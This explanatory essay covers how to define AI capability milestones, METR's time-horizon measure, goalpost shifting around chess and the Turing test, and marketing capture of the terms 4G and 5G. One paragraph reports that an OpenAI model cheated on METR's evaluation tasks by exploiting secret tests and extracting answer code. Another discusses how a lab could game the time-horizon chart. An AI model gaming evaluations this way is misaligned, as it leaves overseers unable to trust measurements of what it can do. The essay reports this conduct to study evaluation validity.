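# How to write AI capability milestones that resist goalpost shifting and marketing capture

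## What a capability milestone definition has to specify

A capability milestone is a stated threshold that an AI system, or any other technology, either has or has not reached. Examples include the numbered levels of driving automation, "can automate an AI researcher", and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with several incompatible definitions. Legislators write milestones into statutes, and companies write them into contracts and safety policies. Forecasters predict when a system will reach them, and advertisers announce that one already has. Reaching a milestone may bring a duty into force, end a licence or settle a bet, so the people arguing over whether it has been reached often have money or reputation at stake. In much of this arguing, both sides agree on what the machine did but disagree on whether it fits the milestone's wording.

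### Constructs and indicators

Most milestone phrases name a construct, the ability people care about, such as general intelligence or the capacity to drive unaided. People can't observe a construct directly, so they observe indicators, such as a test score, a count of repaired bugs, or a distance driven without a crash. Operationalization means choosing the indicators, conditions and cut-offs that make a construct checkable. For example, a school that wants to know whether a child "can read" might check whether the child can read a particular passage aloud in under two minutes with fewer than five mistakes. That rule is usable, but it clearly covers less than the full ability to read.

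The same narrowing happens with AI. Lewis (2026) concludes from this in *General capability* that every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical with it, so no scale has units that always mean the same amount of "better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. This is a bigger problem for claims about size and speed ("a big leap", "exponential improvement") than for yes-or-no milestones, which need only one point on the scale. But whoever defines a milestone still has to explain why that point marks the ability in question, and the reason has to come from outside the scale.

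### The parts of a definition

A definition that can settle an argument fixes nine things.

1. **The system.** Which model, how much human help, and which harness. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, its memory and its number of attempts.
2. **The tasks.** What work, who chose it, and whether the developer could have trained on it.
3. **The conditions and cost.** Time, computing budget, access to the internet.
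4. **The human comparison group.** Beginners, ordinary practitioners or the best in the field, and on what terms they worked.
5. **The success rate.** How often the system must succeed, and whether that means a share of different tasks or a share of repeated attempts at one task.
6. **The cut-off.** How hard the tasks must be, or how high the score, before the line counts as crossed.
7. **The admissible evidence.** The developer's own tests, an outsider's replication or the public record, and what to do with runs in which the system cheated.
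8. **The resolver.** The person or body that decides.
9. **The date** by which it must happen.

A milestone definition should specify the harness, which people leave out more often than they should. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% for $26,000 in the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 in a second harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. Both figures are correct, so a milestone that specified only "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would not settle whether the model had reached it.

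### "AI can do a programmer's job"

Suppose two people read this sentence in late 2026. One runs a small firm and hires programmers job by job. The other manages a team that maintains a large, old codebase. Both read the sentence in good faith and fill in what it leaves unspecified from their own experience.

| Part | The reader who answers yes | The reader who answers no |
|---|---|---|
| System | Best model in its maker's harness, with a person writing requests and checking results | The same model with a staff account and no minder |
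| Tasks | Self-contained pieces of programming | The whole job, including deciding what to build and talking to colleagues |
| Conditions and cost | Anything cheaper than a contractor | The employee's own tools, budget and deadlines |
| Comparison group | A freelancer new to the code | An employee who has known the code for years |
| Success rate | Most tasks, with retries | Nearly all tasks, first time |
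| Cut-off | Work that takes a person a day | Work that takes a person a year |
| Evidence | The program passes its tests | Colleagues accept the code and can maintain it |
| Resolver | The customer | The team's manager |
| Date | Today | After a year's trial |

These two could accept every measurement anyone has ever made and still disagree, because the sentence fixes none of the nine parts.

Published verdicts divide in much the same way. On the September day when GPT-6 Astra came out and an OpenAI executive declared that AGI had arrived, the newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) called the model one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right", for hire at under six dollars an hour. Latent.Space had early access and had used more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on practical tasks of its own choosing. *How good are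 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One of the six was a newer version of Astra, so the negative result was not due to testing an older, weaker system. The verdicts certainly differ partly because "useful enough to hire at this price" and "as good as our staff" are different standards, though both are reasonable readings of "can do the job". The type of work may also have contributed, since Epoch's tasks need not have been programming.

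The evidence row matters as much. The SWE-bench benchmark has models resolve issues in software projects and grades the results with automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the test-passing submissions they reviewed, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. A resolver who counts passing tests would therefore report twice the success rate of one who counts accepted code on the same submissions.

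Ronald Howard of Stanford, a founder of decision analysis, proposed checking for this kind of gap by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but will not interpret a question. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the questioner meant, the question is not yet precise enough. Forecasting researchers, including Philip Tetlock, call this the clairvoyance test. "AI will be able to do a programmer's job by the end of 2027" fails the test because a clairvoyant who knew every program that models will write and every programmer that firms will dismiss would still have to ask which column of the table applies.

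### A worked case: METR's time horizon

The time horizon specifies more parts of a milestone definition than most measures of AI ability do. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. It does not measure how long the model itself runs.

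METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks that a program can score automatically. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Each model then gets six runs at every task, inside a harness and under limits on tokens and time. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

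log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which the curve passes through *p* = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the *t* at which it passes through 0.8.

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, METR put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report on the model. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of about five and a half. Those two numbers determine the whole curve, which would put the 90% horizon near nine minutes, the 99% horizon near half a minute, and GPT-5's chance of success on an eight-hour task at roughly one in four. The 99% figure is calculated from the curve. METR declines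 to report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result.

The definition also has to specify what "50%" means. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer would gain nothing by retrying the tasks it failed every time.

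METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the week-long figure. If it is for 50% success, and Astra's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the horizon at 80% success would be about seven hours. Whether Astra meets a milestone of "a week's work" would then depend on the required success rate, which the headline omits.

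Even with the success rate fixed, the level moves when other parts move:

- **Tasks.** In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The models' estimated horizons changed, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to the new suite and to random noise.
- **Comparison group.** METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted those failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. The humans also had to stop after eight hours, whereas the models in the original study had no time limit, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out.
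- **Analysis.** One corrected modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

These shifts are small compared with the statistical uncertainty at the top of the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a contract had depended on whether the model reached a 24-hour horizon, the best available measurement could not have settled it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, and the November update added longer tasks, though their human times are mostly estimates. The growth rate is more robust, since ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.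 The trend therefore deserves more trust than any single measurement, but a milestone usually depends on a single measurement.

### Whether the indicator measures the right thing

A milestone definition needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. "Scores 90% on test X by 1 June" is clear enough to pass the clairvoyance test, but X may have little to do with anyone's job. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of construct validity in 1955, for traits such as anxiety that can't be measured directly. They argued that no single result establishes it, so investigators have to check whether scores relate to other things as they should if the test measures the construct.

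Nguyen and Fithian ran one such check on the time horizon, whose validity depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They refitted METR's data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise that way over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that went from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one had therefore improved much less than a model that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The horizon is still a usable indicator, but the same proportional increase can represent different gains in capability.

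A larger doubt is whether the results carry over to work outside the suite. METR says that its two-hour tasks correspond to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the gap. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are up to 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and up to 41 times Google's.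 These multiples are rough because they depend on converting scores from a different index into METR's hours. The direction of the gap is better supported, because OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

A definition can also become less valid once it is in use. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers have some room to game the time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the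 two-to-four-hour tasks and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. According to the post, that range probably held only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. If so, a developer could have lengthened the horizon considerably by training hard on such contests, without making the model any better at ordinary programming.

Models sometimes cheat on the tasks used to evaluate them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness, and reported that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated those runs. A milestone based on the time horizon therefore has to specify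 whether such a run counts as a failure, counts as a success or is discarded.

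## Goalpost shifting and honest revision

A precise definition lets people agree on whether a system has passed, but they can still decide afterwards that passing never meant much or that a near miss was good enough. Goalpost shifting means changing what counts as success after seeing the result, either without saying so or without a reason independent of the result. Sceptics do this by raising the bar once a machine has cleared it, and promoters by lowering it to a height the machine has already reached.

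Goalposts may now be shifting in the opposite direction from usual. Musser says in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep humans and machines apart, whereas AI companies now try to erase the distinction. Musser was responding to OpenAI's AGI claim for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If an OpenAI executive declares AGI for a system that falls short of that definition, and doesn't mention the change, the executive has lowered the standard.

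A threshold can be too low without having been lowered to fit a result, though. In 2014 the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Alan Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. It had fooled a third of the judges. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) traces the organisers' threshold to Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The organisers mistook this forecast for his pass mark, but they had not invented the 30% threshold to suit Goostman. The same university group had used it at a contest in 2008, when the best program fell just short.

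Other innocent behaviour can look like shifting. A school that drops its reading test on learning that the pupils had memorised the passage is correcting a bad indicator, because memorisation would have counted against the test whatever the scores were. Two researchers may endorse the same test for years while believing different things about what a pass would mean, and discover the disagreement only when a system passes. People also hold different bars for AGI, so Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Joscha Bach could disagree about Astra without either having changed his mind. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived when models acquired language, a view he had already published with Peter Norvig in 2023. Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, wants a system that learns far more from far less reading.

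### The accusation, premise by premise

The Scientific American article opens with a friend of its writer, who says that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, so the goalposts must have moved. To turn that complaint into a charge against anyone in particular, an accuser has to establish four things:

1. Somebody proposed a test.
2. That person offered a pass as sufficient for the construct, and not just as a sign of it or a step towards it.
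3. A system passed under the conditions that the person stated.
4. The same person now denies that the system has the construct.

Even all four don't prove a shift, because the person may have admitted being wrong about the test and explained why. The friend's version doesn't have all four, because it concerns what most people would have said in 1995, and most people had not proposed a test then.

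### The AI effect

People have complained about shifting goalposts in AI since at least 1979. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field published that year, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect. Its best-known formulation comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) printed it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and named it Tesler's Theorem.

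According to Tesler's *CV*, what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version can be read as a joke about a research field whose problems stop counting as part of it once they are solved. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to reclassify anything a machine or an animal manages to do as something other than intelligence. No milestone can satisfy these people, because their definition rules out every pass in advance.

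It is harder to say how many such people exist. The chorus of critics McCorduck described may have had different members each time. Suppose ten critics each hold a different standard. When a machine meets the lowest one, the critic who held it concedes and stops writing about the subject, while the other nine continue. After five such rounds, an observer who treats the critics as a single group will have seen the standard rise five times, though no critic changed theirs. The AI effect is therefore decent evidence about how public discussion behaves, but poor evidence that any individual critic shifted their standard.

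Sceptics also have a reply on the substance, which is that a pass can show that the test was poor. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when the reply works. If *C* stands for "the system has the construct", then

P(*C* | pass) = P(pass | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(pass | *C*) P(*C*) + P(pass | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

Suppose someone is 10% confident that a machine has the construct, and expects systems with it to pass 90% of the time and systems without it to pass 1% of the time. A pass should raise their confidence to 91%. If they then learn that systems without the construct pass half the time, the same pass supports a confidence of only 17%. So a sceptic can accept the result and still reject the conclusion. But the sceptic needs evidence for moving from 1% to 50%, and dislike of the conclusion isn't evidence. The evidence could come from the way the system passed,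 or from its failure on an easy question that anything with the construct could answer.

### Chess and Go

The accusation of goalpost shifting comes closest to succeeding in the case of chess. Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. The programs that could "will be programs of general intelligence", Hofstadter wrote, and might prefer to talk about poetry. This was a prediction, not a proposed test, but it implies that beating everyone at chess is sufficient for general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter said later, as quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. His objection was that the machine revealed nothing about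 how Kasparov understands a board.

Hofstadter publicly admitted that he had been wrong about chess, which is close to the opposite of goalpost shifting, although those two quotations alone look like a clear case of it. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His reason was that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

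The reason also had support apart from the score. After Kasparov won the 1996 match, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not have answered "What is checkmate?" John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that chess programming had developed as genetics would have if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies to win races. Once programmers selected programs for winning, a win was weaker evidence of any other ability, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* pairs McCarthy's remark with a rebuttal by the chess programmer Anthony Cozzie, who argued that a human player's brain does far more computation than a chess program does, and that searching through moves is simply the most efficient way for an ordinary computer to play. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks brute force is disqualifying in itself,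 but it doesn't address Davis's point about how little else the machine could do.

Others had put more weight on chess than Hofstadter did. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon never withdrew the claim and continued to maintain that computers think, so the accusation of goalpost shifting doesn't apply to him.

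The accusation fails earlier with Go, because it is hard to find anyone who had promised to call a winning program generally intelligent. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players between 2015 and 2017, and few people concluded that it was. George Johnson made a typical statement in *The New York Times* a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, writing that a computer's defeat of a Go champion would be a sign that AI was beginning to become as good as the real thing. Someone could consistently accept AlphaGo's win as that sign and still deny that AI had become as good as the real thing. By 2016, everyone in the argument had also seen a narrow machine win at chess, which gave them a reason to expect the same of Go before AlphaGo existed.

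### The Turing test

Turing clearly proposed the Turing test as a test and meant a pass to count. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, which he thought would reduce the matter to an opinion poll. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. He then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. The five-minute and 70% figures come from his separate prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026) also notes.

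The strongest claim that AI has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first circulated the results in 2025 and published the full study in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the witness and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the AI half the time.

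| AI system | Time limit | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 59% |
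| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The first six rows come from 1,023 games, and the last three come from 396 games with new participants. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked that prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result shows what a model can do when prompted well. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

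Temtsin and colleagues dispute that any of this follows Turing's instructions. They ran the game in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, without a time limit, and the man-and-woman game for comparison, with 37 trials of each. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 trials but told the man from the woman in only 16. The researchers suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes.

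That explanation looks doubtful. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, which is less time than Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted, and their analysis found that game length had no significant effect on accuracy. The model and the prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo was old by the time the paper's latest revision appeared in August 2026, and it was told to use formal language, whereas the successful persona used slang. The comparison game is the more valuable contribution, because it measures the benchmark that Turing set. Interrogators were wrong in 57% of the man-and-woman games. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona prompt fooled people more often than that, but in a different population, so the comparison is rough.

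Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish in May 2026. They preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They also let the model write its own role prompt, which removes some of the experimenters' coaching. The model passed, with judges right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Judges did worst when they relied on colloquial language as the mark of a human. However, the sample was small, and the study counted any accuracy not significantly different from chance as a pass. With 36 games, the model might well have passed even if judges could identify the human two times in three. This criterion gets easier to meet as the sample shrinks, so milestone writers should avoid it.

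So a system, given a suitable prompt, has passed the test as researchers usually run it, but not yet Turing's exact version. The accusation of goalpost shifting fails mainly because the people who now deny that the models think are not the people who offered the test. Turing, who proposed it, died in 1954. Two of its best-known critics, John Searle and Ned Block, may be mistaken, but they haven't changed their position. They argued in 1980 and 1981, more than forty years before language models made the question a practical one, that something could converse perfectly without understanding anything.

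Jones and Bergen now regard the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence, and their evidence goes beyond the pass itself. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and a witness's ignorance was among the most reliable signs that it was human. GPT-4o, despite its knowledge, did no better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models were winning by making mistakes as a human would. This evidence gives anyone who once thought that only an intelligent system could pass a reason to raise the 1% in the earlier example.

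### Why disputes persist without bad faith

Honest people who have read the same papers may still disagree about whether a machine is intelligent. Philosophers described two of the reasons before any machine was capable enough to argue about.

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. The rules for using most words for things in the world cover the cases people have met and leave others undecided. Waismann asked what we should say of a creature that looked and behaved like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether the creature is one, because nobody has needed to decide. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people apply it inconsistently to ordinary piles, which a rule about the number of grains would fix. "Gold" has open texture even if people use it consistently, because no rule covers every case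 that might turn up.

The word "intelligent" came into use for creatures whose abilities tend to occur together. A person who talks fluently about rock climbing, for example, has usually climbed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment in which a language model got the slang and facts of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Someone who used to call fluent speakers intelligent never made a commitment about such a case, so they can hesitate to call that model intelligent without breaking one. They have to decide whether the word applies, and they should present their answer as a decision.

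W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) describes a different difficulty, which arises even over familiar cases. Some concepts, including Gallie's examples of art and democracy, express approval of achievements that have several parts, and people can weigh those parts differently. He pictured a championship with no scoring, in which each team's supporters insist that its style is the proper way to play. The supporters aren't confused, and more facts about the matches won't make them agree. "Intelligence" fits this description well. Agüera y Arcas gives most weight to generality, Bach to efficient learning, and Ben Goertzel, another of Musser's AGI pioneers, to a creative spark that he finds missing in Astra.

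Differences between definitions of AGI caused little trouble while AI was weak. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observes that they once seemed unlikely to matter in practice. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago knows the destination well enough without deciding whether Santa Rosa is included, and the dispute about what counts as being there begins on arrival.

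Irving's comparison explains why people can start arguing now over a word that served well for decades, even though no one has changed the goal. It doesn't excuse someone who set a specific milestone and then disregarded it once it was reached. It also helps little when a payment or a legal duty depends on the exact boundary, so the parties to a contract need to agree on a precise definition before they begin.

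### Checks for honest revision

People will revise criteria, and often should. Three questions help to tell whether a particular revision is honest.

**Did they state their position before the result?** Searle and Block did, and so did Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor when they wrote down the rules of their Turing-test bet in 2002. Hofstadter didn't, and neither did Jones and Bergen when they reinterpreted the test. A late revision can still be legitimate, since people often learn that a test was weak when something unexpectedly passes it. But its only support is the reason given for it, so readers should ask whether that reason would have persuaded someone who didn't know the result.

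**Does it bind in both directions?** Davis fails this test, even though he wrote before Deep Blue won. He freely admitted that Hofstadter's prediction had been wrong, but argued that Kasparov's win in 1996 proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had used a human power of abstraction to find the machine's weaknesses. He added that the essential point would remain even if the next program overcame that power in chess. He therefore counted a human victory as support for the thesis but would not have counted a machine victory against it. A promoter would make the same mistake by crediting the model with a 73% success rate and blaming the prompt for a 36% one.

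One way to apply this check is to ask the reviser what result would satisfy the new criterion, and then see whether people meet it. If most adults have never shown a "creative spark" as the reviser defines it, the lack of one can't be what separates Astra from human-level intelligence.

One sign of an honest revision is that the result under the old criterion is still reported. Segersven and Henttonen expected a fail, published the pass under the rule they had registered, and only then argued that the test is best understood as measuring whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. A reader who rejects the new interpretation can still use the old result. A company that rewrites a threshold in its safety policy could likewise publish its verdict on the current model under both versions. If the verdicts differ, the change of wording decided the outcome, and the company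 has to defend that change.

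## How marketing changes the meaning of a technical term

Marketing capture happens when an interested party keeps a term's prestige while loosening what the term commits the speaker to. For example, a company can apply a milestone's name to a product that falls short of it, without changing the milestone's definition. Unlike goalpost shifting, this doesn't require anyone to have run a test or seen a result. A precise definition gives limited protection, because it can stay unchanged in a technical document while the public learns the term from advertisements.

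### Persuasive definitions

*Persuasive Definitions* (Stevenson, 1938) describes the mechanism. It distinguishes a word's descriptive meaning, the features a thing must have for the word to apply, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval the word carries. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but leaves the emotive meaning roughly as it was, so people transfer their approval to something new.

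Stevenson's first example is "culture". He imagined a community that called people cultured if they were widely read and knew the arts. The community admired such people, so the word became a compliment. Then a speaker who cares more about imagination announces that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accept the definition start to admire imaginative people without hearing an argument for doing so. Stevenson compared such words to prizes, and he regarded "true" and "real" as signs that a speaker is trying to award one. He added that the speaker may do this unconsciously, so marketers can capture a term while believing that their product deserves it.

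People like the technical term "4G" because they expect a faster phone, based on the engineering the term used to describe. If a seller applies the term to a looser engineering standard, buyers still have a good feeling about it, but they also have a belief about the phone that may be false. This makes the capture of a technical term easier to detect than most persuasive definitions, because somebody can measure the phone's speed.

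### Two opposed incentives

An organization wants the threshold for a term to be low when meeting it brings sales, investment or prestige, and high when meeting it brings a tax, a safety test or a duty to report. Procter & Gamble sold Pringles in the United States in tins marked "potato crisps", while arguing in the British courts that Pringles were too unlike potato crisps to be taxed like them. It lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009.

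An AI company could use "AI can do a programmer's job" to mean different things to different audiences. Its sales staff could tell customers that the model does the job, meaning self-contained tasks, while its lawyers tell a regulator that it can't, meaning the whole job. Both statements could be true, and customers and regulators rarely compare what they've been told. If the same definition applied to advertising and regulation, the company would have to accept the regulatory duties that come with the capability in order to advertise it.

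A company also benefits from a strict standard that its rivals can't meet, so it may defend the standard one year and loosen it the next.

### 4G

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum and telecommunications standards, defined its threshold for fourth-generation (4G) networks under the official name IMT-Advanced. The minimum requirements it published in 2008 were that a network carry 15 bits per second to the user for every hertz of spectrum under ideal conditions, in channels up to 40 megahertz wide, for a peak of 600 megabits per second. People often define 4G instead by the early research targets, which were about 100 megabits per second for users moving fast and about one gigabit per second for users who were nearly still.

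The ITU received six proposals in October 2009, and independent groups around the world helped to evaluate them. On 21 October 2010 the ITU (2010) announced that the proposals had merged into two technologies that met every criterion, LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced, which it called "true 4G technologies". The definition therefore had tasks, a cut-off, admissible evidence and a resolver.

However, neither technology was on sale, and American carriers were already selling other technologies as 4G. eWeek's *LTE-Advanced is a 4G Technology, ITU Says* reports that Verizon was about to open "the most advanced 4G network in the world" and expected download speeds of up to 12 megabits per second. That is a fiftieth of the ITU's 600, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the ITU's figure was a theoretical peak in a very wide channel, while Verizon's was what customers could hope to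 get.

T-Mobile was selling HSPA+, an upgrade of its 3G network. Its executive Neville Ray said that HSPA+ speeds "match and often beat" those of WiMax, the technology that Sprint was selling as 4G. If Sprint's network deserved the name, T-Mobile's had a fair claim to it too. A term's meaning can change a lot this way even when every comparison is honest, because each seller compares its product with the nearest rival's rather than with the standard.

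In a press release about a seminar, issued on 6 December, the ITU (2010) still considered IMT-Advanced to be 4G but conceded that the term, "while undefined", might also apply to LTE, WiMax and other evolved 3G technologies that improved substantially on the first 3G networks. It didn't say how much improvement counted as substantial or who would judge.

| Technology | US carrier selling it as 4G | ITU, October 2010 | ITU, December 2010 |
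|---|---|---|---|
| LTE-Advanced | None yet | "True 4G" | 4G |
| WirelessMAN-Advanced | None yet | "True 4G" | 4G |
| LTE | Verizon | Not designated | May use the term |
| WiMax | Sprint | Not designated | May use the term |
| HSPA+ | T-Mobile | Not designated | May use the term if substantially better than early 3G |

AT&T's director of radio standards chaired the ITU working party that made the October decision. AT&T also had a seat on the board of 4G Americas, a trade body whose website, according to eWeek, stated that nobody could credibly call a technology 4G until the ITU had set out its requirements. In January 2011, AT&T began selling its own HSPA+ network as 4G. The company may have favored a strict definition only until it had something to sell, but its behavior also fits with deferring to the ITU throughout, since the ITU had widened the term by then.

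### 5G E

By mid-2018, 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile standards, had already completed the first full set of 5G specifications. In January 2019, AT&T phones began to display "5G E", for "5G Evolution", when they connected to upgraded parts of its 4G network. The upgrades combined several channels, used more antennas and packed more data into each signal, but other carriers had made similar upgrades and still called the result 4G. Opensignal, a company that measures mobile networks, found in March 2019 that AT&T customers with 5G E phones got about the same speeds as Verizon and T-Mobile customers with comparable phones on 4G.

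Sprint sued AT&T in February 2019, citing a survey in which 54% of consumers believed that 5G E was as good as 5G or better. Sprint stood to gain from a high figure, and the companies settled in April before a court could test it. T-Mobile instead complained to the National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's self-regulatory system. The Division recommended that AT&T drop the claims "5G Evolution" and "5G Evolution, The First Step to 5G". AT&T appealed to the National Advertising Review Board, which agreed with the Division in May 2020.

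No one in the case claimed that the network was 5G. The dispute was over whether customers would understand from the word "Evolution" that it was not, and the Board concluded that reasonable customers would still think AT&T was offering 5G. AT&T disagreed with the reasoning but said it would comply. It stopped making the claims in advertisements but left the "5G E" symbol on its customers' phones. By then sixteen months had passed and AT&T had begun selling real 5G, so it had already gained most of whatever benefit the label brought.

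In 2010, both complainants had sold networks as 4G that the ITU had not designated as 4G. That did not weaken their complaints, and rivals may be the only people with enough money at stake to police a term. The reviewers did not have to decide what 5G means, because they only had to judge how customers would understand the advertisement.

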